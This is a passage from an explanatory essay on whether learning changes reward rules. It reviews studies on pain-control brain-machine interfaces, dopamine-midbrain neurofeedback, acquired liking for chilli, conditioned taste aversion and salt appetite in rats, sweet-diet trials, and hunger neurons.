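In most neurofeedback, the person learns and the machine only measures. *Pain Control by Co-adaptive Learning in a Brain-Machine Interface* (Zhang, Yoshida and colleagues, 2020) describes a system built in Japan in which the machine also learned.

On the first day, 19 volunteers received strong and weak electric shocks to the left hand. The researchers adjusted the shocks for each person, aiming for pain of about 8 and 1 out of 10. They then trained a decoder, a program that used brain scans of activity in the insula to estimate whether a shock was strong or weak. It was right 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

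On the second day, a computer chose which of two stimulators delivered each shock. At the start, it had no information about which was stronger. After each shock, it received the decoder's estimate of the probability that the pain had been high, and it treated a low probability as a reward. It then updated the value of the stimulator it had just triggered, and was more likely to choose whichever stimulator had the higher value. The volunteers knew how the system worked and that a clearer brain signal would help the computer give them less pain.

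The computer learned to choose strong shocks less often. They made up 43.5% of the total, compared with the 50% expected from random choice, even though the decoder was right only 56% of the time on the second day. The volunteers' brain activity also changed. To check that the first day's decoder had not just gone out of date, the researchers trained and tested new decoders on each day's scans separately. The table shows how accurately the new decoders told strong shocks from weak ones.

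| Source of the brain signal | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole insula | 64.9% | 56.0% |
| Part of the left insula | 67.8% | 57.5% |
| Pregenual anterior cingulate cortex | 55.3% | 63.0% |

The researchers chose the last two areas because accuracy had changed there, and choosing areas this way tends to exaggerate the change. The figures for the whole insula also fell, and they do not have this problem.

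The pain itself changed little. An earlier version of the paper, *Endogenous controllability of closed-loop brain-machine interfaces for pain* (2018), gives average ratings of 5.9 for strong shocks and 2.0 for weak ones, with no significant difference between the days. The insula's average response did not change significantly either. The pain signal there became harder to read, apparently without becoming weaker.

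Fifteen of the 19 volunteers believed they had successfully influenced the machine. They had pictured pain, distracted themselves or tried to predict the next shock. But the signal the machine used had become less clear, so people's confidence that they control their brain activity is poor evidence that they do.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the volunteers paid more attention to the pain because they wanted to know whether the machine was working. The insula may then have responded to their uncertainty as well as to the strength of the shock, which would have made its activity harder to decode. On the second day, people rated shocks as more painful when they were less certain what was coming, but the difference from the first day was not significant. The periaqueductal gray, part of the descending control pathway, also responded more to strong shocks relative to weak ones, though this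 result only just reached significance (p = 0.048).

A second experiment provided better evidence of descending control. Twenty-eight people used a version of the system based on EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp, while 28 others were given painful stimuli as they listened to an audiobook. Before and afterwards, everyone felt heat rise from 45 to 46 °C and return to 45 °C. People usually react more strongly to such small steps than the temperature change alone would explain, partly because of descending control. This reaction grew in the people who had used the system but not in the audiobook group. Using the system seems to have left the pain pathway more responsive, although paying close attention to pain might have had the same effect without the system.

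The computer's reward rule stayed the same throughout, because a low estimate of pain always counted as good, but how well the estimate matched the pain changed. Zhang and colleagues recommend retraining the decoder from time to time, so even this simple machine would need a changing input to keep working as its designers intended.

### Raising activity in the dopamine midbrain

Other researchers have trained people to control the ventral tegmental area (VTA), a small part of the midbrain that supplies much of the brain's dopamine. In *Neurofeedback-mediated self-regulation of the dopaminergic midbrain*, Sulzer and colleagues (2013) asked 32 people to imagine rewarding scenes while a scanner measured activity in the VTA and the neighbouring substantia nigra. Participants tried to make a ball rise on a screen. When midbrain activity increased, the ball rose for 15 of them and fell for the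 other 17. Romantic or sexual scenes worked best, according to *Voluntary Control of Brain Reward Circuitry*, a note from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA).

Both groups could raise midbrain activity somewhat by imagination alone, before they saw any feedback. Only the people shown the correct display got better at it.

In *Cognitive Neurostimulation* (2016), MacInnes, Dickerson and colleagues asked people to make themselves feel motivated. Some imagined a parent or coach encouraging them, and others imagined scenes in which their efforts succeeded (Duke Today, *Self-Motivation Can Help Tune Your Brain*, 2016). At first, these thoughts did not reliably activate the VTA. The participants then practised with a picture of a thermometer that rose and fell with their VTA activity. Each of the 19 people in this group made 15 attempts of 20 seconds, or five minutes of practice in total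 (Hakimi, MacInnes and colleagues, *Temporal structure of learning to regulate ventral tegmental area*, 2018).

After that, they could raise VTA activity without the thermometer, while people who had received no feedback or false feedback could not. Another group trained with feedback from the nucleus accumbens, a target of the VTA's dopamine cells, and did not learn to keep activity there raised. This makes it unlikely that the VTA group succeeded just because they were trying a second time.

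Hellrung and colleagues combined the data from Sulzer's group with a second study, for a total of 59 people, and found a less encouraging result. They tested how well people could raise midbrain activity without feedback, before and after training. On average, people barely improved, and those who had seen the correct display did no better than those who had seen the inverted one. But individuals differed widely. Among people who had seen the correct display, those who improved more during training also tended to do better afterwards (ρ = 0.62).

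The studies' results may differ partly because they used different comparisons. MacInnes and colleagues compared motivating thoughts with counting backwards in fours, while Hellrung and colleagues compared imagined rewards with rest. A demanding counting task could itself change midbrain activity. The evidence supports the conclusion that some people can learn this skill and use it briefly without a display, but not that training usually produces it.

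Neither of the original experiments shows that people became more motivated in daily life. According to Duke Today, the researchers had not tested whether the training changed behaviour. Gu, Chan and colleagues (2025) did test for a change in craving in a small trial, *Real-Time fMRI Neurofeedback Modulation of Dopaminergic Midbrain Activity in Young Adults*. They taught 20 people at risk of compulsive internet gaming to lower a brain signal using thoughts that help against craving. The signal came from the VTA for the treatment group and from an area unrelated to reward for the others.

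The treatment group reduced its VTA activity more than the sham group did (p = 0.02). Median craving across both groups fell from 61 to 40 and was still 43 a month later, but the fall did not differ significantly between the groups. With about ten people in each, the trial could easily have missed a real difference. But the fall in craving cannot be attributed to control of the VTA, because the sham group, which saw feedback from a different part of the brain, improved too. Practising thoughts against craving may have been enough to reduce it.

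### Reward training and a vaccine

A larger trial looked for an effect on the immune system. In *Upregulation of reward mesolimbic activity and immune response to vaccination*, Lubianiker, Koren and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 85 healthy people to three groups: 34 learned to raise activity in the reward system, which includes the VTA, 34 trained brain areas outside it, and 17 had no neurofeedback. Everyone then received a hepatitis B vaccine. The researchers measured antibodies two and four weeks later, according to a Scientific American report.

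People with higher VTA activity tended to produce more antibodies. However, antibody levels did not differ significantly between the groups (Nature Asia, 2026). This matters because the researchers could randomise the type of training but not how active each person's VTA became. People who raised their VTA activity more might also have been healthier or less stressed, and produced more antibodies for that reason. Tel Aviv University's *Israeli Breakthrough* announced that activating the reward system through positive anticipation "strengthens the immune response", which is a stronger claim than the trial supports.

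Some people in the comparison groups may also have raised their VTA activity, for instance by thinking about something pleasant, which would have made the groups more alike. The Mental Elf, a site that reviews mental health research, notes that strategies based on positive expectations were associated with stronger antibody responses. A larger trial could test this link directly by assigning people to use such strategies. Even a positive result would not show how rewarded people felt, because antibody levels measure the body's response to a vaccine.

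### Why an active reward region does not prove more reward

VTA activity is hard to interpret because the region has several functions. Its dopamine cells respond strongly to unexpected rewards and to cues that predict reward, so a person who vividly imagines winning a race could activate them through anticipation, without much enjoyment. Dopamine also matters more for wanting than for liking, so more of it would not necessarily mean more pleasure. Arousal may also contribute. In the experiment by Sulzer and colleagues, midbrain control was related to skin conductance, a measure of arousal, although the relationship differed between the two groups.

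A scanner that measures blood oxygen does not measure dopamine. PET scans can detect dopamine release with a radioactive tracer that binds to dopamine receptors. Ros, Kwiek and colleagues (2021) wrote in *PET Imaging of Dopamine Neurotransmission During EEG Neurofeedback* that nobody had yet directly examined how neurofeedback affects the brain's main chemical regulators. Using PET during VTA training, and asking people how they felt, would help show whether changes in the thermometer on the screen match changes in dopamine release and in how people feel.

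Even if people did feel more reward, they might not have changed their reward function. Someone who laughs at a remembered joke has not acquired a new sense of humour. Similarly, LeCun's agent could get a low cost by imagining a full battery, without any change to its cost function.

A better test would be to give people an ordinary reward, such as a sip of juice, before and after training, and ask them not to use their mental strategies while drinking it. If the training had changed the reward rule, how pleasant they find the juice should change. Hellrung and colleagues measured how 25 participants responded to winning money, and found that people with stronger responses in the prefrontal cortex were better at controlling the midbrain. This does not show that learning changed their response to money.

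### Which places of change the evidence supports

For reward, the evidence best fits a deliberate input change. People learn to predict which thoughts will move the display, then use those thoughts to give their reward system something to respond to. Meditators who enter jhana may do something similar without a display. A weight change is also possible in the experiment by MacInnes and colleagues, since thinking about an encouraging coach could make a goal count for more while the thought lasts. To test this, researchers would need to measure whether people then work harder for the same reward.

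Cingulate training could affect pain through descending control, because the cingulate connects with the periaqueductal gray. That would also be a change in the input. The training could instead reduce the weight given to pain, and the studies did not measure the signal in the spinal cord, which could have distinguished the two explanations. In the heat test by Zhang and colleagues, a response that depends partly on descending control had changed when tested after people stopped using the machine, which favours a change in the input. None of the experiments found a lasting change in the response to an unchanged signal, which would point to a new reward rule.

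## Acquired tastes and learned disgust

An acquired taste looks more like a new reward rule than anything people have learned through biofeedback. A child who cries at the burn of a chilli may, twenty years later, find dinner dull without that same burn.

### From warning signal to seasoning

The capsaicin in chillies opens a channel called TRPV1 in nerve endings that detect heat and pain. Temperatures above about 43 °C open the same channel (Smutzer and Devassy, 2016, *Integrating TRPV1 Receptor Function with Capsaicin Psychophysics*), so a cold chilli sauce can feel scalding. Nobody has to learn to dislike the burn, even though the sauce does not injure the mouth.

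Paul Rozin and Deborah Schiller interviewed, observed and tested people in Mexico and the United States for *The nature and acquisition of a preference for chili pepper by humans* (1980). The study had 395 participants, according to *Chili pepper preference development and its impact on dietary intake* (Siebert, Lee and Prescott, 2022). The Mexican participants said that families gave young children small amounts of chilli and gradually added more. Rozin and Schiller concluded that this kind of exposure seems to be enough to make people like chilli.

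One explanation is that the mouth becomes less sensitive, so regular eaters feel only a mild warmth. That would be an input change. Another is that people come to associate the burn with a tasty meal, a full stomach or good company, and put up with it for those benefits. That would be a prediction change. Rozin thinks the burn itself becomes pleasant, and this is the only explanation of the three that might require a new reward rule.

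### Do chilli eaters feel less burn?

TRPV1 can become less sensitive. When capsaicin opens the channel, calcium flows into the nerve cell and starts a reaction that makes the channel respond less next time. Siebert and colleagues report that this desensitisation develops after a break of a few minutes and can last for up to a day. Someone who eats chilli at every meal may therefore rarely feel it at full strength.

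Regular chilli eaters seem to feel less burn, at least when it is strong. Stevens and Lawless describe one study in which regular eaters were almost as good as other people at detecting a faint burn, and another in which they responded much less to stronger burns. According to Siebert and colleagues, chilli eaters in the experiment with stronger burns gave an average rating of 5.8, while people who avoided chilli gave 15.0. The review calls this a difference of one-third, but the eaters' average rating was about 60% lower.

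Some of this gap may come from how people use the scale, since someone used to very hot food may call a medium burn mild. People who feel less burn to begin with may also be more likely to start eating chilli.

Even a real loss of sensitivity cannot explain enjoyment. Suppose the burn carries an immediate penalty of 4, and a beginner expects a further penalty of 3 from injury. Learning that chilli is harmless removes the 3, and desensitisation might reduce the 4 to 2. The total penalty falls from 7 to 2, which is easier to bear but still worse than no burn. People who merely tolerated the burn would leave out the chilli unless it gave them something else they wanted.

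### Evidence that people like the burn itself

Chilli often comes with other benefits, so choosing a spicy dish does not prove that someone likes the burn. A better test is to vary the burn while keeping the food the same. In one experiment that Siebert and colleagues review, 40 Americans rated cheese-flavoured potato crackers with different amounts of chilli. During the first minute, while people could still taste the cracker, the burn made it more pleasant. This happened only with a weak burn for people who liked chilli slightly, but with stronger burns for people who liked it more.

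In similar tasting tests in Mexico and the United States, many people most enjoyed chili at a strength just below the one they found unpleasant. This is hard to explain if people only tolerate the burn for the sake of a better meal, because people usually prefer to put up with as little discomfort as possible.

In a British experiment, twelve people ate a spicy meal once a week. They liked it more in the fifth week than in the first, though their ratings fluctuated in between. A follow-up found that ratings of burn and liking were positively correlated (ρ = 0.41). If people had come to like the meal because it burned less, a negative correlation would be more likely. Twelve people are too few to settle the question, but the result agrees with the cracker experiment.

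Personality also seems to affect the pleasure more than the sensation. In a study of 97 people by Nadia Byrnes and John Hayes, those who sought out intense experiences liked spicy meals more, but did not feel a weaker burn. Popular Science's *Love Of Spicy Food Is Built Into Your Personality* quotes the two researchers as describing "an affective shift towards a preference for oral burn". In *Spicy Personality*, Uçuk and Spence (2026) give desensitisation a larger role, and write that it often makes people more willing to accept spicy food. Both views could be right, since a weaker burn might help beginners keep eating chilli until they start to enjoy it.

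Rozin and Schiller suggest two ways the burn of chili pepper could become pleasant. People could come to like it because it regularly accompanies food and company they enjoy. Or they could enjoy the body's alarm because they know nothing is wrong, as on a roller coaster. Rozin later called this second kind of enjoyment "benign masochism".

People's preference for burns close to the limit of what they can tolerate fits the roller-coaster explanation particularly well, as does the behaviour of dogs and pigs in Mexican villages. These animals regularly eat leftovers containing chilli but do not come to prefer it, so associating the burn with food is evidently not always enough to create a liking. A few American pets have come to like chilli, however, so this may not be uniquely human.

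### How illness makes sugar disgusting

Rats cannot report how much they like a food, so researchers film their faces as they taste it. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* describes the taste reactivity test, which Steiner developed with human infants in the early 1970s and Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren adapted for rats. A tube delivers a solution straight into the rat's mouth. Sugar usually makes the rat stick out its tongue and lick its paws, which researchers count as "liking" reactions. Bitter quinine makes it gape, rub its chin and wash its face, which they count as disgust.

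In *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, the researchers gave each rat a millilitre of weak sugar solution over one minute and filmed its face from below using a mirror. The rat does not have to approach the sugar or work for it, so the test can measure liking separately from wanting. It still measures facial reactions rather than feelings, but chimpanzees, horses and human babies make many of the same faces.

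These reactions can change after an animal falls ill. A rat that becomes nauseous after drinking something sweet will later avoid that taste. This is called a conditioned taste aversion, and one pairing with illness can be enough to create it. *Behavioral Disassociation of Perceived Sweet Taste Intensity and Hedonically Positive Palatability* used two pairings because sugar is so rewarding. The researchers let rats drink an 18% sugar solution and then injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. These rats later drank an average of 5.0 ml of the solution, compared with 21.5 ml for rats injected with harmless salt water.

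The rats had learned to report how strong a sugar solution tasted, and they could still do so after the aversion formed. This suggests that the sweet signal still arrived but the rats' response to it had changed from positive to negative.

An animal can avoid a taste without finding it disgusting. A person, for example, may refuse oysters because they expect to be ill later, or because the taste now makes them gag. *Conditioned taste aversion versus avoidance* separated these possibilities by giving rats a drink with a particular taste, followed by a high dose of lithium chloride, one-fifth of that dose, or lactose. All three groups later drank less of it, but only the high dose increased their disgust reactions to the taste. The high dose also made rats less willing to work for the drink, whereas lactose did not.

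The rats given lactose seem to have learned only to expect bad effects from drinking a lot. The high dose came closer to changing the reward rule itself, because a taste that rats normally like produced disgust as soon as it touched the tongue.

### Rats that suddenly want salt

Facial disgust can also come from a prediction. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught 12 rats that when a metal lever appeared, a tube would squirt salt water into their mouths. The water was 9% salt, about three times as salty as seawater. A different lever appeared before sugar water, and a third appeared with nothing after it.

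The rats soon turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They also gaped at the lever before any salt arrived. They approached and nibbled the sugar lever.

After at least 50 pairings of each kind, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that make the body behave as if it were short of sodium. The rats had never been in this state before. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any salt or sugar water.

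The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed, gripped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Towards the end of the lever's appearances, over 80% of them also showed liking reactions. They did not become more interested in the sugar lever or in the lever that predicted nothing, so the drugs had not simply made them more active.

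The researchers did not give them the salty water again until later that day. Liking reactions were then 40 times as frequent as before, and disgust reactions fell by more than half. After several days with normal sodium levels, the rats lost much of their interest in the salt lever, even though they had not tasted the 9% solution again.

The rats approached the lever before they tasted the salt again, and an agent that relied on a stored value for the lever could not have changed its behaviour so quickly. Suppose that 50 bad experiences have given the lever a stored value of −4, that the salt is now worth +4, and that each new taste closes one-fifth of the gap between the two. The stored value would still be −4 when the lever first reappeared, rise to −2.4 after one taste, and become positive only after the fourth.

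They had learned that the lever signaled a salty taste. Experience could not have taught them that the taste would be good, because they had only tasted this solution when it was disgusting. The most likely explanation is a built-in rule that uses both the expected taste and the body's sodium level. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models such a rule by making the value of salt depend on how far the body is from its ideal sodium level.

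For example, if the ideal level is 10 and the current level is 6, a drink that adds 3 reduces the gap from 4 to 1 and gives a reward of 3. If the level is already 10, the same drink creates a gap of 3, so the same rule gives a reward of −3.

Robinson and Berridge prefer a model from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, which adjusts a cue's learned value for the animal's present state. In simplified form, it adds log κ to the learned value, where κ is the effect of that state on motivation. When the state is the same as during training, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the value does not change. If the salt lever's learned value is −4 and sodium depletion raises log κ to 6, its value becomes +2. But κ cannot be a general increase in motivation, because the sugar lever did not become more attractive. Sodium depletion has to affect salt in particular, so the model also requires a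 rule that connects saltiness with sodium.

Other experiments support this view. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes studies in which rats learned to associate a sour or bitter taste with salt. Once they were short of sodium, they sought out that taste even without salt. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that salt normally reduced the activity of dopamine cells in the ventral tegmental area. After sodium depletion, salt produced larger peaks in their activity than sugar did.

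Robinson and Berridge note, however, that rats in earlier experiments failed to choose actions that would earn them salt until they had tasted it in the new state. A cue that directly signals saltiness may engage the built-in rule more easily than a memory of what an action used to earn. The researchers also acknowledge that training with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find a lever attractive.

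The experiment shows that a change from disgust to desire does not prove that a rule has changed, but it leaves open whether learning can change the rule for salt. People experience milder shifts in pleasure every day, because food is more pleasant when they are hungry and warmth is more pleasant when they are cold. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* calls this effect alliesthesia.

### Sweet diets and fatty snacks

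Health agencies, including the World Health Organization, advise people to eat less sweet food partly because they assume that eating it gives people a sweet tooth. *The Sweet Tooth Trial* (Cad, Mars and colleagues, published online in November 2025 and in print in January 2026) tested that assumption on 180 healthy adults in the Netherlands. For six months, the researchers supplied about half of each person's food. Sweet products made up 7% of the supplied food for one group, 35% for another and 80% for the third.

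The participants regularly tasted two lemonades, two custards and two cakes, each at five levels of sweetness. The diets did not change how much they liked any level (p = 0.56), how sweet it seemed (p = 0.99), or how much sweet food they chose at a free breakfast. After the six months, all three groups gradually returned to their usual diets.

The diets differed less than the researchers had planned, because people bought the rest of their food themselves. The low-sweetness group got about 14% of its energy from sweet food, the middle group 21%, and the high-sweetness group 27%, well below its target of 40 to 45%. The usual Dutch diet is about 28% sweet, so even the high-sweetness group did not eat an unusually sweet diet. The trial is good evidence that moderate changes in how much sweet food adults eat do not alter their liking for sweetness, but weaker evidence about large changes. It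 also did not test children, whose tastes may be easier to change.

The funding is another reason for caution. In *Industry-funded study of the week* (2026), the nutrition researcher Marion Nestle lists contributions from the American Beverage Association, the International Sweeteners Association, Cargill, Unilever and other companies. Some of the researchers had also received money from food and drink companies. The sponsors could give advice, but the researchers did not have to follow it.

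The sponsors' interests do not make the ratings wrong. The researchers registered their plan in advance, the staff who collected the ratings did not know who was on which diet, and only 9% of participants guessed the study's purpose. Those interests matter more for the conclusion that the results do not support advice to eat fewer sweet foods. Nestle points out that sugar provides calories without nutrients, which is a reason to limit it whether or not it changes people's tastes.

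A smaller trial seems to point the other way. In *Habitual daily intake of a sweet and fatty snack modulates reward processing* (2023), Edwin Thanarajah, DiFeliceantonio and colleagues asked 49 people of normal weight to add two small yoghurts a day to their usual diet for eight weeks. For 26 of them, the yoghurt was high in fat and sugar. The other 23 ate one with the same calories but less fat and sugar and more protein. Before and after the eight weeks, everyone rated puddings with four levels of fat and apple juices with four levels of sugar.

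| | Sweet Tooth trial | Snack trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 180 in three groups | 49 in two groups |
| Length | Six months | Eight weeks |
| Difference between diets | Share of sweet food | Fat and sugar in a daily snack |
| Liking for sweetness | No difference | No difference |
| Liking for fat-free pudding | Not tested | Lower after the fatty snack (p = 0.015) |
| Wanting or choice | No difference in sweet food chosen | Less wanting for fat-free pudding |
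| Brain responses | Not measured | Higher to milkshake and its cue |

The trials had consistent results for sweetness, the only kind of liking that both measured. They differ because the snack trial also tested fat, and people who had eaten the fatty yoghurt wanted the fat-free pudding less.

The evidence that people also liked the fat-free pudding less is weak. The snacks had no significant overall effect on liking for the puddings (p = 0.31), and the drop for the fat-free one appeared only in a separate, preplanned comparison. The result for wanting is also less secure than it looks, because the paper reports p = 0.039 for the overall pattern, but the test statistic it gives corresponds to about 0.06. People also wanted the fattiest pudding less, which would be odd if the snack had simply given them a taste for fat.

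In the brain scans, the dopamine midbrain responded more strongly when a cue signaled a milkshake, and the insula responded more strongly when people drank it. Brain responses to prediction errors also increased in a learning task unrelated to food. These results suggest that the snack affected how people learn and anticipate, and a change in anticipation could explain why wanting changed more clearly than liking. Edwin Thanarajah and colleagues propose instead that the gut had become less sensitive to fat, so that low-fat food sent a weaker reward signal to the brain, which would be an input change. Neither explanation requires a change in the rule that sets how pleasant fat or sugar is.

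### Could the rule itself have changed?

The liking for chilli is the strongest candidate for a rule change among the human cases so far. Neither desensitisation nor a lower weight can make a burn pleasant, so either the rule for the burn has changed or something else adds enough reward to outweigh it.

Rozin's roller-coaster explanation suggests one possibility, a built-in taste for excitement that people know to be safe. If a burn is worth −2 and the safe excitement it brings is worth 5, the net reward is 3. Learning that chilli is harmless would then turn the burn from bad to good by giving a fixed rule new information.

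Some evidence supports this. People who enjoy a burning mouth are not especially likely to enjoy other kinds of pain, and hardly anyone enjoys chilli juice in the eye, although capsaicin acts on the same channel there. So learning has not changed a general rule for pain, though it could have changed a narrower rule for the mouth. Researchers could test this by letting regular chilli eaters taste a sauce and then telling them that it might have damaged their mouths. If their enjoyment depends on feeling safe, the burn should become unpleasant at once. If learning has changed the rule for the mouth, they should worry about the damage but still find the burn pleasant.

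Conditioned disgust is also more likely to be a changed prediction than a changed rule. Robinson and Berridge's rats gaped at a metal lever, which has no taste, so a rat that gapes at sugar may be reacting to the nausea it expects. Taste aversions tend to fade when an animal keeps tasting the food without falling ill, as a prediction of nausea should. If a new rule had made sugar disgusting, there would be no error to correct.

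## Learned control of hunger

Hunger makes food more attractive when the body needs energy, much as a shortage of sodium made salt attractive to Robinson and Berridge's rats. People also get hungry when they pass a bakery or see that it is noon, though neither depletes the body's energy. Learning may therefore affect hunger itself as well as the appeal of particular foods.

### What produces hunger

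The body stores most of its spare energy as fat. Fat tissue releases the hormone leptin in proportion to its size, so leptin falls when someone loses weight. The stomach makes ghrelin, which stimulates appetite, and the gut releases other hormones that reduce appetite once food arrives.

These signals converge on a small group of cells in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, called AgRP neurons after the agouti-related protein they produce. These neurons become more active during a fast, and switching them on makes a full mouse eat voraciously. Mice stop eating if researchers silence or destroy them, according to *Obesity causes selective and long-lasting desensitization of AgRP neurons to dietary fat*.

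The hormones act at very different speeds. *Dynamics of Gut-Brain Communication Underlying Hunger* (Beutler, Chen and colleagues, 2017) found that the gut hormone cholecystokinin had its greatest effect on AgRP neurons about three minutes after an injection, and peptide YY after about 23 minutes. Leptin took hours to affect them.

### Silence before the first bite

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, expected AgRP neurons to become less active gradually as a mouse ate, as they would if they only tracked hormones and nutrients in the blood. They gave the neurons a protein that glows more brightly when the cells are active, and measured the glow through an optical fibre. An injection of ghrelin increased the glow by 71% within five minutes.

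The researchers then gave food to mice that had fasted overnight. Activity began to fall as soon as the food appeared, and 96% of the fall happened before the first bite. The table shows the change in the glow after five minutes.

| State of the mouse | What appeared in the cage | Change in AgRP activity |
|---|---|---|
| Fasted | Rubber stopper | +5% |
| Fasted | Ordinary chow | −37% |
| Fasted | Peanut butter | −54% |
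| Well fed | Ordinary chow | −5% |
| Well fed | Peanut butter | −24% |

The mice responded to chow in the first trial, but it was their everyday food, so they could already have learned what its smell meant. Chocolate is a better test because they had never encountered it. It also quietened the neurons in the first trial, which suggests that part of the response is built in or carries over from other foods. By the fourth trial, experience with chocolate had made the response more than twice as fast.

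*AgRP neuron activity predicts and tracks the glycemic response to oral glucose* (Glat, Bowen and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer case of learning. Mice received glucose or water through a tube, and their AgRP activity usually began to fall about four minutes before the delivery. Mice that had received glucose in earlier sessions showed this early fall even when they then got only water, but mice receiving their first dose of either liquid did not. Because water contains no energy, a learned forecast is the most likely explanation, although the groups were small, with two to six mice at each dose in some comparisons.

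### Relief that has to be confirmed

Hunger is unpleasant, and relief from it can teach an animal where to find food. *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (Betley et al., 2015) found that mice avoided having their AgRP neurons switched on. When the researchers reduced the neurons' activity, the mice came to prefer the flavours and places that accompanied the reduction.

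Suppose a hungry mouse receives a penalty of 8, and the smell of peanut butter lowers the penalty to 3. This drop of 5 acts as a reward for whatever the mouse has just done, such as turning left towards the smell, and makes the mouse more likely to turn left next time. The mouse gets this reward before it has swallowed anything.

Being near food without eating it seems to give a mouse only brief relief from hunger. Beutler's group put chocolate in a cage so that fasted mice could see and smell it but not reach it. AgRP activity fell by 20% within five minutes, but after 20 minutes it was only 7% below its starting level. When the mice could eat the chocolate, activity fell by 29% and was still down by 25% after 20 minutes.

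The lasting part of the relief depends on calories. Beutler and colleagues infused liquid food directly into the stomachs of mice, so the mice could not see, smell or taste it. The neurons became less active in proportion to the number of calories, whether from sugar, fat or protein, and stayed less active afterwards. Water and the calorie-free sweetener sucralose had no effect. The liquid food worked on the first infusion, so the response does not have to be learned. A learned prediction of food can therefore reduce the hunger signal for some minutes, but the signal returns without calories.

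The idea that hunger works as punishment does not easily explain why an animal keeps eating during a meal, when its AgRP neurons are nearly silent. Chen and colleagues (2015) suggest that mice learn from experience that hunger comes back if they leave food they have found. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* proposes instead that the neurons' earlier activity makes food more rewarding for some time afterwards. After researchers switched on the neurons just once before a meal, mice later overate the food they had been given at that meal. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* traces the delayed effect to neuropeptide Y, which the neurons release. Both explanations could be right, since a signal can be unpleasant while it lasts and still make the next meal more attractive.

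### Forecasts that make hunger worse

Learning can also raise the hunger signal. In *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance*, Walker, Lowenstein and colleagues (2025) took food away from mice at nightfall, when they normally eat most. AgRP activity rose within an hour, although ghrelin, insulin and leptin had not yet changed significantly.

In another experiment, mice earned all their food by poking their noses into a feeding device. When the device stopped delivering food, AgRP activity rose after each failed poke. Over several hours the mice poked less and less, apparently because they had learned that poking was useless, but the hunger signal remained high.

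The rise depended partly on cells in a neighbouring part of the hypothalamus, which the researchers identified by the gene *Sim2*. Silencing these cells delayed the rise by almost two hours. Keeping them silent for weeks made mice eat less, even though food was always available.

Like a nocebo response, such a forecast increases discomfort. It still helps the animal survive, because a mouse that starts searching early has more time to find food.

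### A milkshake with two labels

In the best-known human experiment on expectation and hunger, *Mind over milkshakes*, Crum, Corbin and colleagues (2011) gave 46 people the same 380-calorie milkshake on two occasions. One label described it as an "indulgent" shake with 620 calories, and the other as a "sensible" one with 140. The researchers took blood before people saw the label, after they read it, and after they drank the shake.

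Ghrelin fell steeply after the "indulgent" shake and stayed fairly flat after the "sensible" one. Alia Crum said the drop was about three times larger after the "indulgent" shake in an NPR report carried by MPR News, *Mind over milkshake* (2014). Asked whether beliefs therefore matter more than facts, she replied, "I don't think I would go that far yet".

A ratio does not show how large either fall was. For comparison, *Hungry for compliments?* reports that a real liquid meal lowered average ghrelin from 906 to 502 picograms per millilitre after about half an hour, while ghrelin barely changed in people who had no meal. So it is odd that 380 calories had so little effect under the "sensible" label. Crum's last blood sample came at most half an hour after people started drinking, so ghrelin may have fallen later. The steeper fall could also have started from a higher peak, if people release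 more ghrelin while they look forward to a treat.

According to *The Power of Suggestion*, hunger ratings did not differ between the labels, and the experiment did not measure how full people felt. The evidence is therefore about a hormone rather than hunger, although Crum and colleagues write that people's satiety matched what they believed they were drinking. WBUR (2014) describes a popular reading that thinking of food as a treat might reduce later hunger and burn more calories, but the result does not show this.

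Later experiments have not settled the matter. *The Power of Suggestion* tested nutrient and health labels and found that they changed how full people felt but not their gut hormones, the reverse of the earlier pattern. It also describes an experiment in which a faked demonstration convinced people that a drink would turn solid in the stomach. They felt fuller than people who expected it to stay liquid, and released more insulin and GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces appetite. In another experiment, a placebo supposed to increase appetite did not change hunger but raised ghrelin in women, while one supposed to increase fullness reduced appetite.

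Expectations probably affect both the feeling of hunger and the release of gut hormones, but the two often don't change together. A food label that changes only hormone release doesn't give people much control over hunger.

### Mealtimes, places and memory

Many people get hungry at their usual lunchtime, and some who can afford only one meal a day refuse an occasional extra one because they expect to be hungrier at that hour on the following days. This looks like a learned forecast, but daily rhythms in the body could also produce it without any learning about meals. Mice naturally eat at night, and Walker's mice had their highest AgRP activity early in the night whether their food was removed then or several hours before. Researchers could test the two explanations by moving people's lunch by two hours for several weeks and seeing whether their hunger and ghrelin shift with it.

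People may also eat at noon without being hungry. Raycraft, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Lateral hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone‐expressing neurons*, taught food-restricted mice that a sound meant sugar water. The sound could still make the mice drink after they were given unlimited food, and this depended on a group of cells outside the AgRP population.

Places can have the same effect. *Control of non-homeostatic feeding in sated mice using associative learning* describes full mice that ate more in a place where they had previously found food. To test whether the memory of hunger was enough, the researchers also kept some mice hungry in that place without feeding them. They concluded that the memory of food was the main cause. A familiar dining room may therefore make people want food without making them hungry.

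Memory also helps people to stop eating. In *What Causes Humans to Begin and End a Meal?*, Rozin and colleagues (1998) studied two men with amnesia so severe that they remembered almost nothing for longer than a minute. On three occasions, the researchers offered each man a second lunch 10 to 30 minutes after the first. Both men readily ate it every time, and they usually started a third lunch.

Rozin and colleagues conclude that people decide whether to eat partly by remembering their last meal. Full stomachs were not enough to stop the patients from eating. However, the brain damage that destroyed their memory could also have impaired their ability to notice or interpret fullness. Later tests on amnesic patients found that a food still became less appealing as they ate it, so their senses had not stopped responding to food in general. Two patients are too few to establish whether the cause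 was a missing memory or a missing bodily signal, and people can accept a lunch put in front of them without being hungry.

### Do people learn what hunger feels like?

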